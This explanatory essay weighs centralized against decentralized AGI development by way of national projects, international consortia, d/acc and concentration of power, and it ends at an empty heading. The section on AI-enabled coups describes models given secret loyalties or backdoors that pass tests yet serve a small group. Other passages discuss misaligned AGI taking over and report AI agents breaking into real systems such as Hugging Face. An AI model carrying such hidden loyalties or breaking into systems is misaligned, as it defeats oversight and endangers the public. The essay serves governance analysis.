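# Centralized versus decentralized AGI development and the concentration of power

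## What centralized development means and how it could concentrate power

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work a capable person can do. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all of that work. People who expect such systems disagree about who should build them and who should control them afterwards. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would end up running a single AGI project, and others have called for a "Manhattan Project" for AGI. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed d/acc in 2023, a programme to speed up defensive technologies that do not depend on central control. Advocates of open-weight models want anyone to be able to download, run and modify capable AI. Much of the disagreement is about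 concentration of power, meaning a shift of military, economic or political power to a few people whom others can no longer check or remove.

Power over AI rests largely on model weights and compute. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model. Compute is the chips and computing time needed to train and run a model. Unlike compute, weights are easy to copy. Most of the compute for a new model has traditionally gone into pre-training, the long first stage in which the model learns from an enormous dataset. Developers then fine-tune the model for particular uses. The most advanced models at any given time are called frontier models.

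### Four questions in one word

The terms "centralized" and "decentralized" combine four questions that can have different answers: how many projects train frontier models, who owns those projects, who may use the models or copy their weights, and who decides what the most capable systems will do.

| Arrangement | Projects training frontier models | Owner | Use and copying | Command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
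| State project | One per country or alliance | The state, or companies under contract to it | Whoever the government admits; the weights stay locked away | Officials, up to the head of government |
| Single private leader | One company far ahead, perhaps with stragglers | Its shareholders | Customers pay for use; nobody outside copies | The chief executive and board, unless the state steps in |
| Several competing labs | Several | Separate groups of shareholders | Customers choose among sellers; nobody outside copies | Several chief executives, each over one lab's models |
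| Open weights | Any number | The original developer, who licenses copies | Anyone with enough compute | Each holder of a copy, over that copy |

Open weights settle only the matter of use and copying. A country with five private labs may have no open weights at all, and if a single company trains every model that the rest of the world downloads, that company still decides what the next one will be and whether to release it. (So far the models on offer have also trailed the best closed ones.)

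A government can also control AGI development without owning the companies that do it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites the Defense Production Act, a US law that lets the executive compel companies to accept defence contracts and lets the president control the distribution of essential materials, services and facilities. Those powers might amount to a ban on frontier training outside a government project. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes in *An international project to develop AGI* that several governments fund one project and contract the work out to one or more companies. Half the data centres would be in the United States and the rest in other member countries. The leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches, and each founder would hold only part of the encrypted weights, which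 would make them hard for any one government to copy. Control would be less evenly shared, since the plan is meant to appeal to the United States by offering it a monopoly that it would largely control.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, defines "centralized" narrowly, to mean that only one project does the pre-training. By "western" they mostly mean American. They note in a footnote that a government could centralize development by merging all the existing projects or by shutting down all but the leader. Licences and safety rules do not count as centralization if more than one project may still train.

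American policy in late 2026 falls on the decentralized side of that line, despite the government's involvement. The White House issued an executive order and an industry accord in September. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them at the time. Stan (2026) reports in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the president's Force has four named leaders and no statutory authority. It has nonetheless set a December 31 deadline for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*. They also describe three proposals in Congress that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One of them,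 the MONITOR Act, would require approval before any advanced model's release. Several private labs would continue training models under all three proposals.

Rules may become so strict that a central body in effect decides who trains what. The SAFE AI Act, the strongest of the three, would let a government centre limit how fast a company's models may grow in capability, which is a real form of central command. But several developers would still control the models, and the dangers that worry Hadshar and Davidson come from one project having sole control of them.

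### What a merger removes

Most obviously, merging AGI projects removes the competition between them. The merged project has more resources than any of its parts did, and it no longer has rival labs, which are best placed to catch misbehaviour because they have the expertise to recognise it and a reason to expose it. Rival labs also compete, to some extent, on safety and on showing that their systems serve the customer and not just the developer.

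Centralization also reduces access to advanced AI. Competing companies try to sell better products sooner, to more people and for less money, because a rival otherwise will. A single project lacks this incentive. With AGI, the loss would go well beyond worse products, because people outside the project would lack the tools that people inside it use to plan, invent, persuade and defend themselves. Several labs could also keep their best models to themselves, but each would then stand to gain by selling access while the others held back. This part of the argument therefore seems fairly robust, at least while labs need revenue.

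The remaining mechanism is a closer relationship between the project and the government. Hadshar and Davidson expect any AGI project to work closely with Washington, but there is only one president and officials have limited attention, so a single project would have closer ties than each of five would. It would gain resources unrelated to AI, and the project and the government would become less able to check each other. Power would then be closer to having one centre than several separate ones.

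How much centralization would add to the concentration of power depends on what would have happened without it. If one lab would have pulled far ahead anyway, a merger changes less. A merger could even spread power between countries, if separate American labs would have gained enough of a lead for the United States to dominate China and a clumsy merger slowed them down enough that both countries ended up with a share. The essay gives this scenario little weight because it requires many conditions to hold at once.

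Good design could also reduce this effect. The project might do only pre-training and safety testing, and share its models with many companies that fine-tune them and compete to sell access. The law could forbid it to lobby, buy advertising or invest in media companies, and could require it to publish what its systems can do. Hadshar and Davidson reply that these protections would depend on policy. A lab with rivals has to sell good products to survive, whereas a monopoly sells them because a rule requires it, and a project with enormous power and close friends in government is well placed to get the rule changed. That seems right, but competition also depends on policy, since a government determined to merge the labs could presumably order it. Still, the labs would have to be merged before anyone could abuse the combined project, and a merger would be hard to carry out quietly.

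### Seizing power without soldiers

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentration of power alone does not establish catastrophe, and that one also has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the usual corrections fail. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar offered such an explanation in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025).

People trying to seize power have always needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies, and citizens to comply, so an attempt collapses when enough of them refuse. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), in which the AI company Anthropic sets out how its Claude models should behave, calls these people the "many hands" that power grabs have required. If AI can do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader no longer needs their cooperation.

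*AI-Enabled Coups* identifies three risk factors.

- **AI workers loyal to leaders.** A head of state could replace officers and civil servants with systems that obey the head of state personally, whatever the law says. A chief executive could do the same to the engineers, lawyers and security staff who might otherwise refuse an order or go to the press.
- **Secret loyalties.** Someone with control over training could give a model a hidden bias towards a small group. It might shade its advice in the group's favour, or carry a backdoor that only the group can use. Company heads are better placed for this than presidents, because their staff build the models. A military robot could pass every test the army sets and still serve its maker on the day of the coup.
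- **Exclusive access.** A few people might have superhuman help with weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking before anyone else does, and use it to gain ground until they can take over. They could sit in a ministry or in a company's executive suite.

The best reason to worry more about presidents than about companies is that a company has no army. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) ranks a private company as the least likely kind of AGI developer to become a de facto world government, because its home state starts with far more force, can monitor the company, and can take it over. According to the same note, if a company did escape state control, its AGI would by default answer to the chief executive or to the firm's governance rules, and a chief executive with such a system could outwit the board, collude with it, or ignore it.

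The state's advantage in force also has to last long enough for the state to use it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) observes that if growth keeps accelerating, a small early lead becomes proportionally larger, even when everyone is on the same path. Suppose a company is six months ahead of its rivals. While output doubles every year, the company produces about 1.4 times as much as they do. If output later doubles every month, the same six-month lead means it produces 64 times as much. At some point on that path, the lead becomes a decisive strategic advantage, large enough for the company to overpower all its rivals combined. Nobody knows whether growth will accelerate like that, or whether shortages of chips, energy or factories would stop it.

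The argument that AI could enable a coup is a forecast based on how past coups failed. It assumes that armed forces and ministries will hand over much of their work to AI without keeping people who can override it. If they do, merging AGI projects looks dangerous, because it puts the people who control training and the people who control the army in the same organisation, and leaves fewer outside experts able to spot a hidden loyalty in an AI system. However, fierce competition between projects may also make it easier for a chief executive to skip the checks that would find a hidden loyalty, by claiming there is no time for them.

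Anthropic wants Claude to act as one of the "many hands" that an illegitimate seizure of power requires, and to refuse to help even when the request comes from Anthropic. This would stop a customer, and perhaps an executive who only types an instruction. It offers much less protection against someone who can retrain the model, and Anthropic concedes that it has no full solution.

### Weighing an accident against a seizure

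Having several projects carries its own danger, because each is another chance to build an AI that nobody can control. Even within a single lab, reducing the risk of losing control can increase the risk of concentrating power. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes this as a dilemma: AGI whose goals conflict with ours might take over by itself, while AGI that reliably pursues human goals would give whoever monopolises it more power than any human can plausibly be trusted with.

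Some invented numbers help to show the trade. Suppose five independent projects each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophic accident. The chance that all five avoid one is 0.98 multiplied by itself five times, or about 90.4%, so the chance of at least one accident is

$$1 - 0.98^5 \approx 9.6\%.$$

A single project run with the same care has a 2% chance. That is a large saving. Now let *s* be the chance that somebody seizes power through the single project, given that it avoids an accident. Assume for the moment that a seizure is exactly as bad as an accident, and that five labs watching one another bring the risk of seizure to zero. The two arrangements are equally dangerous when

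$$0.98\,(1 - s) = 0.98^5, \quad\text{so}\quad s = 1 - 0.98^4 \approx 7.8\%.$$

Five projects are safer than one if the single project's risk of seizing power is above 7.8%. That threshold doubles to about 15.5% for someone who thinks a permanent dictatorship is half as bad as the accident. It rises only to 8.7% if the five projects have a seizure risk of their own of, say, 1%.

This result depends mostly on the assumption that accidents at different projects are independent, which is doubtful. Labs hire from the same pool of researchers, read the same papers and train their models in similar ways, so a flaw in one lab's method may well be present in the others. Suppose half of each project's 2% risk comes from a flaw common to all five. The chance of at least one accident then falls to about 5.9%, and a seizure risk of 3.9% is enough to cancel the advantage of merging. If all of the risk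 comes from a shared flaw, merging does not reduce the chance of an accident. Labs can also make each other safer, since one that finds a better way to control AI may publish it, though it may equally decide that the method is worth more as a trade secret.

The assumption of equal care is just as doubtful, and it could be wrong in either direction. If competition pushes each of the five labs up to a 3% risk, the chance that at least one has an accident reaches 14.1%, and merging them into one careful project is worthwhile unless the seizure risk exceeds 12.4%. If instead the merged project runs a 5% risk because it is hurrying to beat China and has no domestic rival to point out its mistakes, the threshold drops to just under 5%.

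The example also treats an accident at one of five labs as no better than an accident at the only lab. The other four labs might have well-behaved AI of similar strength to fight back with. Whether that would help depends on the offence–defence balance, or how easy a technology makes attack compared with protection. And the example counts projects, although the risk comes from training dangerous models. A single project that trains five such models in succession, each with an independent 2% risk of an accident, again has a 9.6% risk overall.

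## The case for a national AGI project and the objections to it

Aschenbrenner doubts that AGI development will stay split among several labs for long. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that the US government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thinks the government is more likely to form a joint venture with the AI labs and big cloud companies, under contracts like those the Pentagon has with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, than to nationalize the labs outright. The labs would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Companies would have a larger role than they do in nuclear weapons, where they may build components but never possess a finished bomb.

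Aschenbrenner insists that his main claim is descriptive: Washington will do this whether or not it is a good idea. Much of the chapter nevertheless argues that it should. That argument has five premises:

1. Superintelligence will decide military power. It will probably make the whole US arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and a lead of a few months could settle a war.
2. Private labs cannot keep their weights from foreign spies.
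3. No chief executive should command such a weapon, whereas the state has a chain of command and checks that have lasted for centuries.
4. Competing labs would race past safety problems, and regulation is too slow to stop them.
5. Only a government can build a coalition of democracies and keep superintelligence from hostile states and terrorists.

### Rivals and the size of the lead

The case for a national project depends heavily on the premise that superintelligence would decide wars, because without it there is little reason for a wartime effort. But if the premise is true, rival governments can work that out too. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the assumptions behind a race also make it self-defeating. A state that expects to be permanently subordinate has a reason to attack before the other side finishes. Racing also leaves less time to learn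 how to control the system. And a government that wins gains an overwhelming advantage over its own citizens as well as over foreigners, which threatens the liberal democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predict that states will resort to sabotage well short of war, disabling a rival's bid for AI dominance by hacking its data centres or, if that fails, bombing them. A huge computing site in the desert would be hard to hide. Aschenbrenner also expects attacks, which is why he wants the government to defend the data centres. Several private labs with the same lead would be tempting targets too, so merging them into a national project would not create the danger, though it would make the purpose of the lead harder to deny.

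How much lead would a merger buy? According to Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?*, putting the country's compute under one organisation would bring the growth of training runs forward by about a year, even without much other help. Epoch's baseline is fourfold growth a year, so a year's gain means about four times the compute, which is roughly what four equal labs would have if they pooled everything. More generally, merging *n* equal labs saves

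$$\frac{\log n}{\log 4}\ \text{years}.$$

If China responds by merging four equal labs of its own, it also gains a year, and the American lead returns to its original size. If China has only two such labs to merge, it gains six months, and the American lead grows by six months.

Forethought thinks China probably would respond, and lists other things that could use up the gain: bureaucracy, less innovation, and Chinese attempts to slow the United States down, perhaps by blockading Taiwan. A longer lead also helps safety only if the project's leaders are willing to use it to pause. Pausing would be politically hard for a government that had merged the labs to beat China. Trump said in September 2026 that the AI race would have a winner and a loser and no "second place" (NPR, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

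### Keeping the weights from spies

Aschenbrenner thinks security alone justifies the project. He argues that if the Chinese intelligence services made stealing the weights their top priority, a company would need help that only the state can give, including strict vetting, constant monitoring and physical protection of the data centres. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that China has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab already. Outsiders cannot easily check that, but the general worry is reasonable. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* cites a RAND study which found that stopping well-resourced thieves may be impossible without government help.

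Even if labs need the government's help, they don't necessarily need to merge. As Forethought points out, the government could provide strong security to several labs, or require it of them and let the prospect of enormous profits motivate them to comply. A single project would have more money and fewer separate systems to defend, but it would also be a more valuable target, so attacks might come earlier and be more serious. If it grew much bigger than the old labs combined, it could also have more staff and buildings to infiltrate.

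Forethought guesses that a merger would do more to protect the weights from weaker thieves than from China, which has both great skill and the strongest motive. If so, a merger would help with Aschenbrenner's fear that dozens of rogue states will get copies, but would do little about his main fear, theft by China. A June 2026 presidential memo aims to provide the protection without the merger. It directs agencies to guard frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries while deepening their partnerships with AI companies, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026).

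### Who could refuse an order

The argument about command is the hardest of the five to dismiss. Aschenbrenner thinks a chief executive with superintelligence could plausibly overthrow the US government, and he has little faith in the labs' own governance. (OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and he was back within days.) The US military could already seize power, but on this view laws, courts and norms stop it, including the norm that generals refuse illegal orders. Nobody tries to check the government's nuclear weapons by letting private companies have their own.

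That comparison is an argument against letting several companies have their own armies, which the case for several labs doesn't require. The state can keep its monopoly on force while more than one organisation knows how to train and inspect the models that the armed forces use.

The larger problem is that automation could remove the military officers who might refuse a president, as *AI-Enabled Coups* warns. Aschenbrenner similarly explains in a footnote that a chief executive's coup would not need the cooperation of the lab's employees, because AI would have replaced most of them by then. Elsewhere in the chapter, he expects billions of superintelligent agents to be in charge of the economy and the military.

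Constitutional checks all ultimately rely on people putting the law above the leader. A court can declare an order illegal, but somebody has to enforce the ruling. Congress can withhold money, which is a serious threat while the project needs trillions of dollars but a much weaker one if its AI can earn that money. Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials, which would screen them before they gained power but not restrain them afterwards. Even an election depends on people who count the votes honestly and refuse to serve a loser who stays in office.

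Checks and balances might survive if the government kept humans in the most important posts, or if the AI systems replacing them would refuse unlawful orders and somebody outside the president's control could verify that. Aschenbrenner doesn't claim to have worked this out. He writes that people have given scarcely any attention to how the checks and balances would function. His argument makes a good case for public authority over superintelligence, but a much weaker one for placing the only project under the executive branch.

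Secrecy would further weaken these checks. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that secret development leaves a very hard safety problem to a few insiders and lets a small group gain great power before the public knows about it. Most of Congress, and even the vice president, did not know about the Manhattan Project. Aschenbrenner says the United States probably shouldn't repeat that. But he also wants researchers to work in sealed facilities under constant monitoring, with less freedom to leave, and those conditions would hinder a whistleblower about as much as a spy. Inspectors with security clearances who report to Congress could ease this conflict between security and oversight, but they would need enough technical skill to understand what they saw.

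### Racing and alliances

Aschenbrenner fears a situation in which safety tests on the next system look ambiguous and a three-month delay would help, but intelligence reports indicate that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He doesn't trust competing startups to decide well whether to delay. But the pressure to hurry in his example comes from China, and a national project would face it just as strongly. Merging the labs removes only the domestic part of the race. Some of that might return as rivalry between teams inside the project, Forethought notes, while regulation could slow several separate labs together.

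The evidence on how labs behave under competition is mixed. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes New York Times reporting that OpenAI ignored security concerns its staff had raised months before its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Executives had called for faster testing. But NPR reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns in late September 2026, even though many rivals could have taken its customers. OpenAI was also under heavy public scrutiny by then, so this may not show what it would do with less attention on it.

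The claim about alliances is true in the narrow sense that companies can't sign treaties. One of Aschenbrenner's two precedents is the Quebec Agreement, a secret wartime pact in which Britain and the United States pooled their nuclear work and promised not to use the bomb against each other. The other is Atoms for Peace, which offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. He imagines a similar bargain in which countries give up their own superintelligence projects in return for a share of the benefits and a promise that nobody will use superintelligence offensively against them.

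A government can negotiate such agreements without owning a lab. The United States and China agreed in September 2026, when American AI development was private, to set up a channel for AI-related incidents. Enforcing a ban abroad is harder and might well require the state to have the best models for its own defence, but it could buy them from several suppliers. A single American project cannot easily make its promise of restraint believable, because a country with a decisive strategic advantage can break its word and nobody can punish it.

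### Designing a safer single project

A national project could be limited to pre-training and safety testing, with private firms adapting its models and selling access. This would improve on Aschenbrenner's version, in which civilian uses come after the initial danger has passed, because people outside the government would have capable AI during the years when a power grab is most likely. But the project would still decide which models to release. A hidden loyalty in the original model might also survive the firms' adaptation, so the firms would need a legal right to inspect how the project trained it.

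*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* takes no position on whether to centralize and asks how to make a government project less dangerous. It proposes seven features:

- reporting rules and protected channels for dissent
- pause protocols, which both technical staff and leaders could trigger
- a board of technical experts, with legal power from Congress to block new training runs
- internal auditors, and a separate team to estimate the risk of catastrophe
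- a geopolitics division, with plans for crises such as stolen weights or an internal power grab
- research on ways to verify international limits on AI
- limits on how much authority AI systems have when they do the project's research

Under the reporting rules, technical teams would report at regular intervals, whenever they scaled up compute by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a capability on a predetermined list. Emergency reporting would be based on CRITIC, a US system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour.

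Most of this would help against accidents, where everyone in charge wants to know about problems. A power grab is different because the person who receives the warning may be planning it. Reports of dangerous capabilities would go to the board, to nominated officials in the executive branch, and to the project's audit and risk teams. The board is the most promising check of these, since its authority would come from Congress. Its ability to restrain a determined president would depend on who appoints and removes its members, and on whether anyone could continue training after it refused permission.

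An international project is meant to solve this by giving other governments a share of control. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. A global moratorium would make it the only body allowed to develop advanced AI. This would end the race if every important country joined and complied. But it would also leave no outside project to turn to if the consortium went wrong, which is close to Buterin's objection to a world AI body.

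Forethought's later plan is smaller and more detailed. It is modeled on Intelsat, the international satellite consortium. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making chips. Members would need the consortium's approval to train a model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> arithmetic operations. Forethought hopes that a coalition is less likely to turn authoritarian than a single democracy, because each member fears the others and will demand protection.

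The voting rules decide how much protection they get. The United States would hold 52% of the shares, enough to win any ordinary vote alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what values to give it, need two-thirds. The other founders hold 15% between them, so together with the United States they reach 67%, just over the line. Another 10% belongs to countries that follow the rules, and the last 23% is for sale, including to companies, whose shares carry no votes. If companies bought all of it and only voting shares counted, the American share of the vote would be

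$$\frac{52}{77} \approx 67.5\%,$$

and the United States could take major decisions alone as well.

The plan's summary guards against this by also requiring the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, but the draft treaty omits that condition, which ought to be restored. The proposed kill switches would give the smaller founders a more physical veto, though the note concedes that Washington might not accept them. It suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be free to destroy them. The note's author has since become more hesitant about the idea, partly because of a growing belief that ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as intended.

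### The forecast so far

The closest thing to an official endorsement came in November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The commission recommended multiyear contracts and funding for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, which could all remain separate, although the name suggests a single laboratory.

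A year later, Trump launched the Genesis Mission through an executive order, which Ballotpedia's *Launching the Genesis Mission* dates to November 24, 2025. The government's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes it as a programme to use AI for science that brings together 15 federal agencies, industry, universities and the national laboratories. The programme is large and centrally coordinated, and the president's science adviser oversees it, but it applies AI to research and does not put frontier training in one organisation.

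The military has been buying AI from many suppliers. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* announced deals in May 2026 to put AI from eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, on classified networks. Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* notes that the national security memo that followed in June calls for faster adoption of models from multiple vendors. An executive order the same month lets developers give the government access to new models up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order explicitly rules out creating a mandatory licence, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

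The "Super Intelligence" order of September 2026 changes less than its name suggests. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order tells agencies to replace the words "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", keeps the existing legal definition for now, and gives the science adviser 60 days to draft a new one. In a more substantive industry accord signed alongside it, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised internal controls, independent auditors, and board committees to read the auditors' reports. Duball found no announced means of enforcement, though the accord says it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

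In October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal efforts. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and it reports to the president and the White House chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its other members are the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office. The Force brings AI policy closer to the president and the intelligence agencies, which could matter a lot if it later gains real authority. For now it coordinates federal agencies, and the government deals with several competing labs.

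None of these steps amounts to a single project. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) credits the United States' lead in AI to its industry's talent and to its refusal to burden that industry with regulation. The administration gives this as its reason for leaving AI in private hands. It is also the simplest argument against nationalization, that the government shouldn't take over an industry that is working. Aschenbrenner accepts most of this argument. He calls himself a big believer in the private sector and says he changed his mind about AGI only after joining a lab. He argues for a takeover on the grounds that skill at bringing a product to market is little evidence of fitness to command a weapon.

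His forecast has not failed yet. He expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, and the project to be under way sometime between late 2026 and 2028. He also expected frightening demonstrations, such as AI autonomously hacking critical systems, to help convince officials that a government project was the only plausible response. AI agents did hack real systems in 2026, but the government responded with a voluntary accord and a task force rather than such a project.

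Forethought argues that centralization is not inevitable, and the record so far supports that view. Heavy government involvement has coexisted with eight military suppliers. Economies of scale are real, but if pooling all the compute gains about a year, a lab that falls behind can still catch up, at least while progress stays near its recent pace. Even Aschenbrenner's comparison to Boeing and Lockheed Martin supports this view, since the Pentagon has the two companies bid against each other.

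## Buterin's d/acc: defensive technology instead of central control

Vitalik Buterin shares Aschenbrenner's fear that a few people could use superintelligence to control everyone else, but he doesn't think choosing the right few people is the answer. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he explains the danger with the Chinese proverb that the sky is high and the emperor is far away. Even a despotic empire left people some practical freedom, because no emperor could watch every province and local officials diluted his orders as they carried them out.

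Modern transport made distance less of an obstacle to concentrating power, which Buterin thinks partly explains the totalitarian empires of the 1940s. AI could remove limited attention as an obstacle too. In 2023 OpenAI served over 100 million customers with 500 employees. Buterin fears that similar technology would let a political elite of 500 people, or even a board of five, keep tight control of a country. Such a government wouldn't have to ban protests, because it could identify the protesters and quietly go after them later.

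With robot armies, rulers would also no longer need obedient soldiers, either at home or in foreign wars. Until now, even dictators have had to justify a war to the people fighting it. With surveillance everywhere, opponents would have no remote region in which to regroup, so such a regime might last forever.

Surveillance alone doesn't produce tyranny, though. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, is puzzled that Apple, Google and Microsoft aren't much worse than they are, given that they know far more about him than the East German secret police knew about East Germans. This is presumably partly because courts, competitors and their own staff constrain these companies, but a small group with AGI might escape all three constraints.

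### Why easy defence should favour freedom

Buterin's remedy depends on the balance between offence and defence. When attack is easy, people either live with constant fighting or accept a strong protector, who may then stay in charge permanently. Small communities can look after themselves when defence is easy, so they have less need of a powerful centre. Technology shifts this balance, but the profit motive doesn't reliably favour inventions that help defenders. Buterin therefore argues that people should deliberately speed up protective technologies, especially those that work without a central operator.

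Switzerland is Buterin's main historical example. Its cantons hold much of the power, voters decide major questions by referendum, and many residents don't know who the president is. He attributes the system's survival partly to good political strategy and partly to mountains that make the country hard to invade. He thinks the open Eurasian steppe had the opposite effect.

These cases illustrate the theory but hardly test it, and Buterin himself notes that local bosses can steal and oppress when the central power is far away. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he writes that he wants defence like Switzerland's, not like the lords and castles of medieval feudalism. Castles are awkward for the theory because they were excellent defensive technology and didn't depend on the king, but they gave power to whoever could afford to build one. Defensive technology limits power only if ordinary people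 have it too. A modern equivalent of the castle owner might be a regime whose computers nobody can hack and whose robot police nobody can disable.

Buterin divides defensive technology into four areas. Physical defence includes infrastructure that keeps working in a crisis, such as the Starlink satellite internet that kept Ukraine connected during the war. Biological defence includes air filters, which slow any airborne virus, natural or engineered, without lockdowns. In cyber defence, zero-knowledge proofs let people prove a fact without revealing the data behind it, so a voter could show that she is a citizen who hasn't voted yet without revealing her identity. For information, Buterin likes Community Notes, a fact-checking system on Twitter (now X) that favours notes that users across the political spectrum approve of.

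The air filters fit d/acc best because nobody can switch them off remotely. Starlink fits it poorly because one company controls the network. Solar panels with batteries, which Buterin mentions in 2025, would have been a better example.

Nielsen doubts that people can easily sort technologies into offensive and defensive ones. Nuclear powers often describe their weapons as defensive, and a group can kill people by withholding a vaccine. Buterin accepts that some cases are unclear, but the four examples above suggest that many others are clear enough to act on.

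Paying for defence may be harder. Nielsen points out that markets supply too little safety, and that the makers of Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created. Buterin concedes that avoiding central points of control rules out many business models. Under deep funding, one of his proposals, jurors judge which of two projects contributed more to some result, and competing AI models extend those judgments to a much larger set of projects. Governments could pay far more, but a central body would again be choosing what to build.

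### Nine polls on monopoly and delay

In November 2023 Buterin asked his followers on three platforms whether they would prefer a single group to monopolize highly advanced AI with a ten-year head start, or everyone to wait ten years for it. On each platform, he ran a separate poll for each of three possible monopolists (a corporation, a government and a multinational body). A majority preferred the delay in all nine polls, by at least two to one in seven of them.

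Buterin admits that each sample was small but thinks the uniformity of the results makes up for it. That deals with only one of the problems. If every poll had been an independent coin toss, delay would have won all nine with a probability of

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^9 = \tfrac{1}{512}.$$

Luck is therefore a poor explanation, even if some people voted on more than one platform. The choice of audience is a much better one. As Nielsen notes, Buterin's followers tend to be interested in alternatives to state-run currency, so one would expect them to oppose centralized solutions. Collecting far more votes from the same audience wouldn't correct this bias.

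The polls are more useful for comparing the three monopolists. Respondents rejected a company, a government and an international body alike, which shows that this technically minded community objects to monopoly as such. The polls are weak evidence of what the general public thinks, and they offered no third option, such as several regulated labs.

Still, the polls raise the possibility that nobody builds the dangerous system for now, which debates over national projects tend to leave out. Buterin wonders whether people would prefer a ban on extremely advanced AI research, perhaps with exceptions for biomedicine, to licensing that leaves AI in fewer hands. The permitted models might have to be open source, which would reduce the profit motive and widen access. He raises the idea reluctantly, since the same essay argues that delaying technology by even a decade does enormous harm.

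Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed something similar in September 2026 with their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026).

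A delay that covered everyone would be the most direct protection against a monopoly on superintelligence. It would need an enforcer, but a department that can only forbid a system has much less power than one that owns it. The main danger is exemptions. Buterin expects any government to exempt its own military and the companies that work closely with it, which would turn the delay into a state monopoly. He also argues that a delay is unstable because whoever cheats most effectively gets ahead. He grants that nuclear non-proliferation has worked so far, but he doesn't think such restraint can last forever.

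### Why many AIs might not stay in balance

Opponents of a single project often hope for what Buterin calls polytheistic AI, in which many people and companies develop many AIs and none becomes far more powerful than the rest. Buterin worries that this arrangement is unstable, partly because of his experience with Ethereum, which he co-founded.

Ethereum's participants run client programs, which follow the network's rules and check its transactions. The community tries to keep any one program below half of the network. Prysm once had a share above 70%, and bringing it below 45% took deliberate effort and social pressure. Buterin concludes that markets don't preserve this kind of balance by themselves, and notes that many markets have turned out to be natural monopolies.

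Keeping AI developers in balance would probably be harder. People could see that Prysm's share was too high and switch to another program, and Prysm couldn't use its popularity to become more intelligent. An AI that improves itself could use each improvement to make the next, so the strongest system might pull ahead very quickly. Buterin sees no outside force that could restore the balance once AIs are more powerful than people. Nielsen is also very sceptical, because information industries are often winner-take-all.

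Neither shows that one AI must win. Self-improvement could slow down, or rivals could copy a breakthrough before it becomes decisive. But anyone who defends competition between labs as a check on power has to explain what keeps the competition going, and market forces alone are not a sufficient explanation.

Buterin also worries that even if several superintelligences held one another in a stable balance, humans could become something like their pets. He prefers AI that extends human thought. In image editing, a modest example, an artist would work on a picture with the AI and correct it in real time instead of typing one request and accepting the result. Later, brain–computer interfaces could cut the delay between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds, and eventually people might upload their minds to computers.

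But Buterin also argues that civilizations where humans play a secondary role will outcompete those that insist on human control. Someone who wants quick results has the same reason to make a tool work without a human. A faster interface would help, but it wouldn't make the human think faster. Nielsen considers chess a partial counterexample, since computers play far better than people and people still run the game. But tournament rules keep computers out of human chess, and business and war have no such rule.

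These tools could also concentrate power in whoever makes them, and a company that can read from and write to its customers' brains would have a lot of it. So Buterin would like a security-focused open-source movement to lead the work. Nielsen replies that only a tiny fraction of people can modify open-source software, though he grants that a superintelligent assistant might do some of that for the rest.

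### If there is no time to build defences

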